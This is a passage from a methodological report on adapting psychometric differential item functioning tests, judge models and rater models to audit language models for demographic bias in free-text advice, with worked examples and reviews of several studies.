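The US government's national school assessment, NAEP, uses nearly the same rules. Its *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* specifies the 5% significance level for the test against zero. Values of 1.0 and 1.5 on the delta scale correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89.

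At −1.91, the invented question is well past 1.5, but it does not differ significantly from zero and therefore falls into class A. The gap is large, but 80 people are too few to establish it. A 95% confidence interval on the delta scale runs from about −4.4 to +0.5, which includes both an enormous disadvantage for the focal group and a slight advantage. So class A covers questions with little DIF as well as questions with too little data to tell. With the same pass rates and more people, the class changes:

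| People per group | Odds ratio | MH D-DIF | χ² | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.25 | −1.91 | 1.6 | A |
| 80 | 2.25 | −1.91 | 4.0 | B |
| 400 | 2.25 | −1.91 | 23.0 | C |

Maeda and Lu write that each question usually requires hundreds of people per group, if not thousands. Even that may not be enough for class C, because Zwick found that the class C rule often detects little of the DIF present in large samples. One reason is that the estimate itself has to reach 1.5. If a question's true value is exactly 1.5, random error will put the estimate below 1.5 about half the time, however many people take the test.

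When assembling a test, ETS staff choose class A questions first and turn to class B if they run short. They may use a class C question only if the test's specifications require it, and they must document why, get an independent reviewer to agree, and justify the judgment that it is not unfair. If ETS finds a class C question after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on it decide whether to remove the question before ETS reports any scores.

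### Logistic regression and gaps that change with ability

In the worked example, the odds ratio is 2.25 in both strata. This is *uniform* DIF, in which the group difference, measured as an odds ratio, is the same at every level of ability. The gap in percentage points still shrinks from 20 to 10 as both groups' pass rates approach 100%. In *non-uniform* DIF, the difference changes with ability and may reverse direction.

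Mantel-Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose 8 of 20 low scorers and 16 of 20 high scorers in the reference group pass a question, while 12 of 20 pass in each stratum of the focal group. The question favours the focal group among low scorers and the reference group among high scorers. The two effects cancel, and α = (1.6 + 3.2)/(3.6 + 1.2) = 1. Each group's overall pass rate is 60%, so comparing raw pass rates shows no difference either.

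Logistic regression can find both kinds. Berger and Tutz (2015), in *Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees*, trace its use for DIF to Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers in 1990. For a single question, testers fit the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G).

P is the probability that a person passes, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing. S is the person's score on the matching variable, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. For the reference group, β₀ is the log-odds when S = 0, and β₁ is how much the log-odds rise with each point of S. β₂ is the difference in log-odds between the groups when S = 0, and β₃ is how much that difference changes with each point of S. The DIF is uniform if β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, and non-uniform if β₃ is not zero.

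Testers fit the equation with and without the group terms, then use a *likelihood ratio test* to check whether those terms improve the fit by more than chance would. With S coded as 0 for the low stratum and 1 for the high stratum, the first example has β₂ = −0.81, which is −ln(2.25), and β₃ = 0. The p-value for β₂ is about 0.12, so this test does not establish the gap either. In the second example, β₃ is −1.79, which the test would detect with enough people.

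The regression can also handle more than two groups, or a trait such as age that has no natural groups. Berger and Tutz combine it with a method that searches for where to split people into groups. In simulated data on 800 people and 20 questions, they made two questions harder for people above a cut-off on one continuous trait, and harder still for some of those people depending on a second trait. In the result they show, the method recovered both patterns and flagged no other question. A researcher who compared only groups chosen in advance could easily miss such a combination.

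### Measurement invariance

DIF concerns single questions. The broader requirement, that a whole test should measure the same thing in the same way for everyone, is *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the definition that William Meredith published in 1993. Let X be a person's answers, ξ the trait that the test is supposed to measure, g the person's group and F the probability distribution of the answers. The test is invariant if, for every level y of the trait and every group g,

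F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

A question is invariant if, among people with the same level of the trait ξ, group membership gives no further information about how someone will answer. Equality of opportunity similarly compares people only with others who are alike in the relevant respect. A question with differential item functioning (DIF) violates this condition. Because ξ can't be observed, a DIF test matches people on a score instead, and a bad matching score can make an invariant question appear to have DIF.

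Researchers often check weaker versions. A common model for answers on a scale is

Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the answer to question i, τᵢ is a starting level, λᵢ (the *factor loading*) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is random error. *Metric invariance* requires only that the loadings λᵢ be the same in every group. The starting levels may differ, so a test can satisfy it and still contain uniform DIF. If the loadings differ, the gap between groups grows or shrinks with the trait, as in non-uniform DIF.

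Sühr and colleagues use the definition to criticise giving language models tests designed for people. Without invariance between people and models, the same score may not mean the same thing for both. In their example, a personality test counts agreement toward a trait on some questions and against it on others. A model that picks the same option every time therefore gets a middling score that closely resembles a person's.

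### Studies that apply DIF around language models

*Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2022) tested an automated scorer of spoken English. Google's software transcribed the speech of schoolchildren in grades 2 and 3, and BERT, an early language model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The study covered 9,505 answers to one question, and each answer typically lasted about five seconds. The researchers compared girls with boys, and children whose home language was Spanish with children from six other home-language groups. Holding overall proficiency constant, they estimated how hard the question was for each group and how sharply it separated strong speakers from weak ones.

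Kwako and colleagues found no significant DIF after correcting for multiple tests, but this is weak evidence that there was none. Five of the 14 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The closest to significance was the question's difficulty for children from Vietnamese-speaking homes, with a p-value of 0.0025 against a threshold of 0.0018. They used a strict version of the correction. The more common version would have set the threshold at 0.0036, making that result significant. They draw no general conclusion from one question and plan to extend the work to longer answers and older children.

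In that study the language model marks the answers. In the other three, language models give them. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, asked whether translating a question changes its difficulty for language models. They gave about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, two translated sets of questions. One was MGSM, with 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and the other was a selection of 400 questions from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in seven languages. They modelled the chance that model i answers question j correctly as

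P = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ converts log-odds into a probability.

Most models do worse in Swahili than in English, so a raw comparison would make nearly every Swahili question look faulty. To separate this general effect from changes in particular questions, Dhar and colleagues aligned the difficulty scales using *anchors*, the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested the rest. On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions showed significant DIF relative to English. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%.

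The average shifts, 1.14 and 1.50 in log-odds, correspond to roughly 2.7 and 3.5 on the delta scale. Only 1.2% of the school questions in Maeda and Lu's data showed DIF of 1.5 or more between boys and girls. Test writers had already tried to remove bias from those questions, and estimates from only 100 models are noisy, which inflates an average of absolute shifts. But noise alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The result also depends on the anchors being sound. If translation made all of them harder by the same amount, the method would treat that as a general effect of the language and give wrong estimates for every other question.

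Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between developers in the results of 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They sorted the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse, then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. To set the threshold for flagging a request, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 requests and logistic regression flagged 17.

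HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on their scores within each type instead of their overall scores, the Mantel-Haenszel flags fell from 13 to 1 and the logistic flags from 17 to 2. This looks like Zieky's geometry problem. Whether a model reproduces copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text, so models with the same overall score may differ on those requests without any of the requests being faulty. But Stewart and colleagues point out that the narrower scores could also hide real differences between developers, because those scores are calculated from the same requests being tested. Models from one developer also share training methods, so 21 OpenAI models provide less evidence than 21 independent test-takers would.

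The same study found a clear case of impact without detectable DIF. Models available only through their developers averaged 0.776 on HarmBench, and models with downloadable weights averaged 0.507. Neither test flagged any request after matching models on the overall score or on any of the narrower scores.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared chatbots with students to find the exam questions on which cheating with a chatbot would help most. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 students had taken and 40 questions from a university entrance exam with over 4,800 test-takers. Six chatbots each answered both exams 20 times, giving 120 sets of answers per exam. To test each question, they matched chatbots with students by their scores on all the other questions.

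Mantel-Haenszel flagged 46 of the 62 questions, and logistic regression flagged 20, all among the 46. But the two methods give opposite results for which group has the advantage on all 20. On chemistry question 16, for example, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs were correct, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list it as a chatbot disadvantage. Noise would not reverse all 20, so the most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels in one of the analyses. The logistic regression results are more believable because they agree with the raw scores on question 16.

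Zeinfeld and colleagues also prefer logistic regression because of a check for false alarms. They reran both tests 50 times with random students in place of the chatbots, so that every flag was a false alarm. Mantel-Haenszel raised scattered false alarms on both exams. Logistic regression raised none on the entrance exam, and on the chemistry exam its results were unstable only for questions that separated strong from weak students poorly. This comparison is useful but slightly unfair to Mantel-Haenszel, because the minimum effect size they required for logistic regression was harder to reach. It also can't reveal false alarms that arise because 20 runs of one chatbot resemble each other far more than 20 students do. Matching chatbots with students also assumes that equal scores reflect equal ability in both, which Sühr and colleagues dispute.

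### What free text lacks

All four studies have the same basic ingredients.

| Study | Fixed items | Respondents | Groups | Matched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwako and colleagues | 1 speaking question | Schoolchildren | Gender, home language | Estimated proficiency |
| Dhar and colleagues | 250 maths problems, 400 general questions | About 100 models | Language of the question | Ability, aligned by anchor questions |
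| Stewart and colleagues | 398 harmful requests | 81 models | Developer | Tendency to refuse |
| Zeinfeld and colleagues | 22 and 40 exam questions | Students, 120 chatbot runs | Human or chatbot | Score on the other questions |

An audit of salary advice does not start with the items, matching variable or population of respondents that these tests require. Its scenarios are not yet items, because nobody can pass or fail a question like "How should I negotiate my starting salary?" Without passes, there is no total score to use as a matching variable. An auditor also usually tests only one model, so a thousand answers are a thousand draws from one respondent rather than answers from a thousand people who differ in ability.

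An audit also differs from an exam in that the group is that of the person asking the question, not the person answering it. The study by Dhar and colleagues comes closest to an audit, since the same models answer every version of a question and only the prompt changes. But each of its questions has a correct answer in every language.

Free-text responses can be marked pass or fail when there is a standard to mark them against. In HarmBench, the standard for every request is that the model should not help. Two other language models rated each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it the top rating. Salary advice has no such standard, so an auditor has to decide which features of an answer to mark, and how, before filling in a Mantel-Haenszel table.

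## Turning free text into something that can be scored

A *scored criterion* is one feature of an answer that someone can mark, such as whether it mentions flexible hours, what raise it recommends, or how warm its tone is on a scale from 1 to 5. In an audit, scored criteria take the place of exam questions. The auditor has to choose the criteria and will miss any difference they don't cover.

Social scientists faced the same problem with speeches and open-ended survey answers. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the rule that turns a text into a number or category a *codebook function*, g. If Y(w) is a model's answer to a request with a woman's name and Y(m) its answer with a man's name, the effect of the name is

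E[g(Y(w))] − E[g(Y(m))],

where E is the average over many answers. Once g is fixed, this is an ordinary difference between two averages. The result depends on the choice of g, so a claim that a model treats two groups alike is incomplete until it names the criterion.

### Counting words

The simplest approach is to count every word in both sets of answers and look for words that one group gets more often. Ranking words by the ratio of the two counts puts rare words at the top, because a word that appears three times for one group and never for the other has an infinite ratio. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), which compared the vocabulary of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate, dealt with this by adding a few imaginary occurrences of each word to both groups' counts before comparing them.

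Let y₁ and y₂ be a word's counts in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ the total numbers of words, a the imaginary occurrences of this word and A the imaginary occurrences of all words together. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)].

Dividing δ by its approximate standard error, √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)), gives a z-score, which is large only when δ is large compared with its uncertainty. In this invented example, each group's answers contain 10,000 words, and the auditor adds 1,000 imaginary words to each group in the same proportions as in all the answers combined.

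| Word | Women's names | Men's names | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sabbatical | 3 | 0 | 3.04 | 1.2 |
| flexible | 60 | 30 | 0.63 | 3.0 |

"Sabbatical" has the larger log-odds ratio, but only "flexible" has a z-score that would rarely occur by chance. Even this z-score overstates the evidence, because its formula assumes that every word is an independent draw, while one answer about sabbaticals may use the word three times. To get a trustworthy p-value, the auditor should shuffle the names among whole answers and correct for testing thousands of words.

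Word counts take little computation, anyone can repeat them, and they can turn up differences that nobody predicted. But they ignore meaning. "Accept the first offer" and "don't accept the first offer" contain nearly the same words. The words that differ most between groups may also be useless. A chatbot that greets its users by name will write "Emily" only to users named Emily, so the auditor should delete the names before counting.

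### Ready-made classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. Sentiment classifiers score how positive or negative a text is, and toxicity classifiers flag insults and abuse. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced *regard*, which measures how favourably a text presents a person or group. A sentence such as "She was delighted with her new career as a thief" has positive sentiment but presents her unfavourably.

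These tools suit text that describes people. They are much less useful for advice, because polite answers that recommend 8% and 12% will get almost the same scores on all three. Similar toxicity or sentiment scores are therefore weak evidence that the advice was equally good. A difference in scores can also mislead, because an answer that warns a woman about pay discrimination contains more negative words than one that doesn't, but may be more helpful.

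Classifiers can also be biased. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English. If a chatbot copies its user's dialect, a toxicity classifier with this bias could score two answers differently even if they give the same advice.

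### Rubrics fixed in advance

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for marking them. For the salary question, the criteria could be what percentage the answer recommends, whether it mentions flexible hours, and whether it warns that the user might lose the job by negotiating. A simple program can usually extract the percentage. The other two criteria need a person or a *judge model*, a language model that scores the answers of the model under test.

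Each criterion should cover one feature that two markers could agree on. "Does the answer tell the user to ask for more than the offer?" requires much less judgment than "Is the advice empowering?", because a marker may have different ideas of what empowers women and what empowers men. Such precise criteria are also crude. If the criterion is whether the answer mentions flexible hours, a passing mention and three paragraphs both count as a yes.

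Length needs its own criterion because longer answers mention more things. If a model writes 20% more for one group, that group's answers will tend to score higher on almost every criterion of the form "mentions X". An auditor can compare answers of equal length, but this may hide a real effect, because a user who gets a shorter answer may also get less advice. It is better to report the difference both with and without adjusting for length.

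A rubric is the strongest basis for testing a specific suspicion, because it picks up meaning that word counts miss and the auditor writes it before seeing any answers. The number of tests is also known, so the auditor can correct for multiple testing. However, a rubric covers only the differences its author thought of. An auditor worried about salaries may never think to check whether one group gets simpler explanations.

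### Letting a model find the differences

A language model can read both sets of answers and suggest how they differ. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) developed an early version in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. One model read samples from two collections of text and proposed descriptions, such as "is more formal". A second model checked how often each description was true of texts in each collection. Their best system produced a description similar to a human-written one for 76% of the 54 pairs of collections tested. That system used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models.

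This method can find differences in meaning that no one anticipated, but it can also easily find differences that are not real. Suppose the name has no effect, and 200 independent features each appear in half of a model's answers. An auditor collects ten answers per name. For any one feature, the chance that the two groups differ by six answers or more, for example eight against two, is about 1.2%. The chance that at least one of the 200 features differs by that much is 91%. A model that reads all twenty answers will probably propose such a feature. If the auditor then tests it on the same twenty answers, a split of eight against two gives a p-value of about 0.02, which looks like evidence of bias.

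Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this. The auditor may have tested only one feature, but the model picked it from a large, unknown number of features it could have proposed.

The solution is to find features in one half of the answers and test them in the other. The auditor gives the first half to the model, turns its suggestions into a rubric, and marks only the second half. A feature that stood out by luck in the first half has the same 1.2% chance as any other of showing a gap that large in the second. The auditor now runs one test per feature in the rubric, so the usual corrections for multiple testing work.

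Egami and colleagues recommend this split for a second reason. If the auditor builds g from all the answers, each answer's score depends on which other answers were in each group. A different random assignment of names would have produced a different g, so the name no longer has one fixed outcome to affect. Building g from separate answers removes this dependence.

Survey researchers can't easily get more respondents to make up for splitting their data, but an auditor can just ask the model for new answers. If a claim is meant to apply beyond the original requests and names, the auditor should use different scenarios and names in the second half. The auditor also shouldn't revise a feature after it fails in the second half, since that turns the test data into discovery data.

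### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

The audit of ChatGPT by Eloundou and colleagues combined a fixed rating of harmful stereotypes with features found using a model. It covered six OpenAI models and 66 tasks in nine domains, and compared names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The requests came from real conversations, some from public collections and others from ChatGPT's own users. For each request, the researchers generated answers with different names in ChatGPT's stored information about the user. Using real requests is a major strength, because invented prompts may over-represent topics on which the auditor already expects bias.

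The researchers used GPT-4o, which they called a *language model research assistant*, to read and compare the answers. This let them analyse millions of conversations and protected users' privacy, because they worked with overall patterns in the private chats instead of reading them. To check the model's ratings, they had people rate examples from the public chats.

To rate a pair of answers, GPT-4o considered two imaginary chatbots. One gave answer a to women and answer b to men, as the real chatbot had done. The other gave answer b to women and answer a to men. GPT-4o rated how strongly each chatbot showed a harmful stereotype. If s is that rating, the score for the pair is

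h(a, b) = s(a to women, b to men) − s(b to women, a to men).

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of h. If the name has no effect, each pair is equally likely to occur in either order, so the scores average zero even if GPT-4o makes many mistakes. For example, if it wrongly detects a stereotype in 2% of pairs, it will also wrongly detect one in about 2% of the reversed pairs, and these errors cancel. GPT-4o can therefore be used to measure very rare stereotypes, although its errors add noise and so increase the number of conversations needed. This cancellation fails if an answer contains the user's name, because GPT-4o could then identify which of the two chatbots was real.

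The subtraction also means that a model can score near zero on average if it follows a stereotype on some requests and reverses it on others. A low score shows that harmful stereotypes do not predominate in one direction, but users may still get different answers.

OpenAI put the rate of harmful stereotypes across all tasks at about 0.1%, or about 1,000 cases in a million conversations. For older models, the rate reached about 1% in some domains. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, and the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Stereotypes were most common in long, open-ended answers, and story writing was the worst task. OpenAI also compared models before and after the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, and found that it greatly reduced the stereotypes.

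For the discovered features, GPT-4o read pairs of answers to the same task, proposed ways they differed, and then labelled answers for those features. In stories, the main character's gender tended to match the gender suggested by the user's name. Users with women's names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. Neither difference is necessarily harmful, since a user may like a story about someone like them, and simple language is often good writing. But a woman who asks a technical question could reasonably object to an answer that leaves out the technical part.

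Human raters agreed with GPT-4o more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial and ethnic ones. GPT-4o also found fewer racial and ethnic stereotypes. The models may have shown fewer of them, or GPT-4o may have been worse at recognising them.

OpenAI still reports a version of the gender measure in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.5, the user opens each test conversation with "Hi, I'm" and a name, then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. OpenAI chose the more than 600 requests because GPT-4o-mini had given very biased answers to them. GPT-4o is still the judge. OpenAI describes the requests as ten times harder than ordinary use and divides the score by ten to estimate the difference in biased answers between men's and women's names.

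| Model | Reported score | Score before dividing by ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

The scores show no clear trend. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 performs on a par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It would be misleading to compare these scores with the 0.1% from 2024, which is about a tenth as high, because the requests, the way of giving the name and the calculation have all changed. Dividing by ten also assumes that the hard requests exaggerate bias by the same factor for every model, which seems unlikely because OpenAI selected them based on one old model's failures. A newer model could have learned to handle these requests and still show stereotypes on others. OpenAI kept the same test in its 2026 card for GPT-5.6, which shows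 the results in a chart.

Keeping the same judge, such as GPT-4o, makes scores from successive models easier to compare. But people checked GPT-4o's ratings of answers from models of its own time, and it may be worse at spotting subtler stereotypes in answers from today's much more capable models.

### How errors by the judge distort a comparison

Suppose a feature is present in a share p of answers. The judge marks it in a share s of the answers that have it, and wrongly marks it in a share f of those that don't. The auditor will observe a rate of

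s × p + f × (1 − p).

If the scorer's true positive rate (s) and false positive rate (f) are the same for both groups, scoring errors shrink a real gap but don't create one. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, true rates of 70% and 30% are measured as 66% and 34%, so a gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to 32.

Errors that depend on the group are more serious. Suppose half the answers to each group mention flexible hours, and the judge wrongly reports a mention in 10% of the answers without one, for both groups. But it catches 90% of the real mentions in answers to women and only 80% in answers to men. The observed rates are then 50% and 45%, a five-point gap that comes entirely from the judge.

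A judge model might well make such errors, since it was trained on text similar to that used to train the model under test. It might rate the advice "Be firm about what you want" as bold for a woman but ordinary for a man. The easiest precaution is to hide the group cue. The auditor removes the signature from the request, replaces names and gendered words in the answer with neutral ones, and presents the answers in random order.

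Hiding the cue does not always work. An answer that warns "women who negotiate are sometimes seen as pushy" reveals the user's gender, and deleting the sentence would remove the difference that the audit is meant to measure. Some criteria, such as whether a pair of answers follows a gender stereotype, also require knowing or assuming which answer went to which group. For these criteria, the swap that Eloundou and colleagues used is a better safeguard.

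An auditor can also test the judge by giving it the same answer twice, once with a woman's name attached and once with a man's. If the marks differ consistently over many answers, the name must be influencing the judge. This test needs the same precautions as the audit itself, such as using several names and repeating the marking. A judge that passes may still make group-dependent errors, for example if it is worse at recognising a feature in the style that the tested model uses for one group.

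To catch that, people have to mark a sample of the answers without seeing the names, and the auditor has to estimate s and f separately for each group. A single agreement figure isn't enough, because 90% overall could be 95% for one group and 85% for the other. High agreement is also easy to achieve for rare features. If 2% of answers contain a stereotype, a judge that never reports one will agree with a perfect marker 98% of the time. Estimating an s of about 0.9 to within five percentage points takes around 140 answers per group that really contain the feature, so for rare features the auditor must search for more examples. The human markers also make mistakes, and they may share the judge's stereotypes.

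### The Rasch rater model

Psychometrics has a more systematic way to separate the strictness of a marker from the quality of the work. It extends the model of ability and difficulty that Dhar and colleagues used, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a version with several raters to language models that rate hate speech. For comment n, survey question i, rater j and response category k, the model is

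ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that the rater chooses category k, such as "strongly agree", and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the category just below it, such as "agree". The comment's hatefulness is θₙ. The question's difficulty, δᵢ, is high for questions that raters answer yes to only for extreme comments, such as whether a comment calls for genocide. The rater's *severity*, αⱼ, is their reluctance to choose higher categories, so a severe rater calls fewer comments hateful. τₖ is the added difficulty of moving up to category k.

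For example, if θ = 1.5, δ = 0.5, α = 0 and τ = 0.3, the log-odds are 0.7, so the rater is about twice as likely to choose the higher category as the lower one. For a rater with α = 0.7, the log-odds are zero and the two categories are equally likely.

Rater bias toward particular groups, or *differential rater functioning*, appears as an extra term:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − βⱼₘ.

Here m is the group the comment is about, and βⱼₘ is the change in rater j's severity for that group. Sachdeva and Boudol report exp(β), an odds ratio. A value below 1 means the rater more readily rates comments about that group as hateful. If β = −0.4, the odds ratio is 0.67, and the odds of choosing the higher category are about 1.5 times what the rater's usual severity would predict.

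Sachdeva and Boudol used the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about each comment they rated. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments, which targeted 14 identity groups. They kept θ and δ at the values calculated from the human ratings, so that β would show where a model's ratings differed from people's.

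Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 had a significant β. Chance would produce only about 13 at the 10% significance level, the loosest one marked. All nine models had a lower threshold for calling comments about Muslims hateful, and most had a lower one for comments about Jews. The threshold was generally higher for comments about gay people. Thresholds for comments about Black people were generally higher in the more capable models and lower in the less capable ones.

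These results are strong evidence that a judge model can be stricter about some groups than others, but they don't show whether the models or the human raters are right. If the human raters too often failed to recognise hatred of Muslims, a fair model would also get an odds ratio below 1. The comments about Muslims also differed from those about other groups, so a model may have reacted to a kind of insult that was common in them. Finally, the models rated comments written by people, not answers from chatbots.

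The study also found that reversing the order of the ten questions made four models score significantly more severely. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds of choosing a higher category by nearly half. An auditor should therefore apply the same rubric questions to every answer, either in a fixed order or in an order randomised the same way for both groups.

For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the response categories did not work as a scale, because the hurdles τₖ did not rise from each category to the next as they should. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). High agreement between judges therefore doesn't prove that a five-point scale has five meaningful points, and merging some of them may be better.

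Using the rater model to audit advice requires evidence besides the judge's marks. If a judge gives lower marks for confidence to answers written for women, the answers may be less confident, which would lower θ, or the judge may apply a stricter standard to them, which would raise β. The equation contains only the difference θ − β, so an auditor can't tell which is true from the judge's marks alone. Sachdeva and Boudol could separate the two only because they estimated θ from human marks. An auditor can do the same with a sample of human marks, or can attach different names to identical answers, which holds θ constant.

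### What the aiDIF package estimates

Exam boards that replace human markers with AI need to know whether the change disadvantages anyone. *Differential Item Functioning for AI-Scored Assessments* (Hait, 2026) documents aiDIF, a free software package that checks for this by comparing differential item functioning (DIF) under human and AI marking.

For each exam question, aiDIF uses an intercept d, which measures how easy it is for a test-taker of a given ability to get marks. Let R and F be the reference and focal groups, and let H and A be human and AI marking. What Hait calls *differential AI scoring bias* (DASB) is

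DASB = (d_FA − d_FH) − (d_RA − d_RH).

DASB is how much easier a question becomes for the focal group when an AI takes over the marking, measured by the intercept, minus the same change for the reference group. If the AI is more generous to both groups by the same amount, DASB is zero. In an invented example, the intercepts are 0.5 for the reference group and 0.2 for the focal group under human marking, and 0.6 and −0.1 under AI marking. DASB is (−0.1 − 0.2) − (0.6 − 0.5) = −0.4. The question already had DIF of −0.3 under human marking, and AI marking widened it to −0.7.

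Like a DIF test, the method has trouble detecting a bias that affects every question equally. The intercepts come from four separate analyses, one for each combination of group and marker, and the analyses may have different zero points. A uniform AI bias against the focal group looks the same as a shift in one zero point. The package can estimate the shared shift and subtract it, but this assumes the AI is unbiased on most questions and would remove a uniform bias along with the shift.

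Without this subtraction, a test can often find bias where there is none. Hait simulated an AI whose marks depended less strongly on ability than human marks did, with the two groups half a standard deviation apart in ability. At a 5% significance level, the unadjusted test wrongly found bias about 16% of the time, while the adjusted test stayed at the intended 5%.

Usually people and the AI mark the same answers, so their marks are correlated. The package can estimate this correlation by repeatedly resampling the test-takers and redoing the analysis. Ignoring the correlation normally makes the p-values too large, so real biases are harder to detect. Hait also warns that finding significant DIF in a question under AI marking but not under human marking isn't enough to conclude that the AI introduced a bias. One result may fall just above the threshold and the other just below it, so the auditor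 has to test the change in DIF between human and AI marking directly.

The package needs two groups of test-takers and a measurable ability, which an audit of salary advice doesn't have. The audit can still subtract the human gap from the judge's gap using simple percentages. Suppose people who can't see the names find flexible hours mentioned in 60% of a sample of answers to women and 50% of answers to men, while the judge model finds them mentioned in 66% and 50% of the same answers. The human gap is 10 percentage points and the judge's is 16, so the judge seems to have added six points. But subtraction won't detect a bias that people and the judge share.

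## Applying the DIF idea to scored answers

Once someone has marked each answer against a rubric, an auditor has a table of passes and failures much like an exam board's. To judge whether a DIF test makes sense for this table, the auditor has to decide what takes the place of the test-taker, the question, the group and the ability.

| In an exam | In an audit | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
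| Test-taker | One sampled answer | All the answers come from one model, which has no spread of abilities |
| Question | A scenario or a scored criterion | An answer responds to only one scenario, and the criteria may not measure one thing |
| Group | Demographic prompt variant | The auditor assigns it |
| Ability | Whatever is the same for both variants | It is the request itself, not a score |

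The group is the easiest part of DIF to carry over. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) includes experimental conditions among the groups that a DIF analysis can compare, and a signature on a prompt is an experimental condition.

It is harder to decide what counts as a question. If each scenario is a question, no answer has a total score, because an answer about a marketing manager's salary can't also be scored as a response to a request for a fairytale. If each scored criterion is a question, an answer has a total, but it may be meaningless. Adding up "mentions flexible hours", "recommends at least 10%" and "warns that the offer could be withdrawn" doesn't measure any single quality, and a higher total isn't clearly better.

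Researchers have published parts of this mapping. Dhar, Stewart and Zeinfeld and their colleagues all used models as test-takers on fixed questions. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* had four models fill in a depression questionnaire as people of different demographic groups, and found gender DIF that did not match the pattern in human data. In an audit, the model answers members of a group instead of playing them. The closest precedent is *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which subtracts a model's score on each questionnaire item in English from its score on the same item in Chinese. It explicitly avoids calling the result conventional DIF because the method doesn't adjust for an underlying trait. The full mapping in the table, which applies to free-text answers to users, is this report's adaptation and not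 an established method.

### An identical request does the work of matching

Ideally, an exam board would test the same person twice, once as a member of each group. Since it can't, it matches people from the two groups who have similar scores and hopes they are alike in everything else that matters.

An auditor can come much closer to the ideal, because the same model answers the same salary question, word for word, whether it is signed with a woman's name or a man's. If every name goes with every scenario, neither group gets harder requests. The two sets of prompts then differ only in their signatures, so any difference in the average answer, beyond chance, must come from the signatures. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) makes this a design rule for the same reason. Because there is no difference in ability to remove, comparing pass rates is enough.

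This argument covers everything that comes with the name, including the social class it suggests and the change in wording. It fails if the scenarios are unevenly split between the groups, but comparing answers within each scenario fixes this. That comparison is a kind of matching, and it is safe because the auditor chose the scenario before the model answered, so the name can't have changed the scenario.

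### Matching on the answer

Length, tone and total quality are different, because the name may have changed them. Suppose an auditor compares only answers of similar length. In the two invented cases below, each group gets 100 answers, and the auditor counts how many mention stock options.

| Case | Answers | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | Long | 56 of 80 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
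| Hidden gap | Short | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Hidden gap | All | 60% | 40% |
| False gap | Long | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
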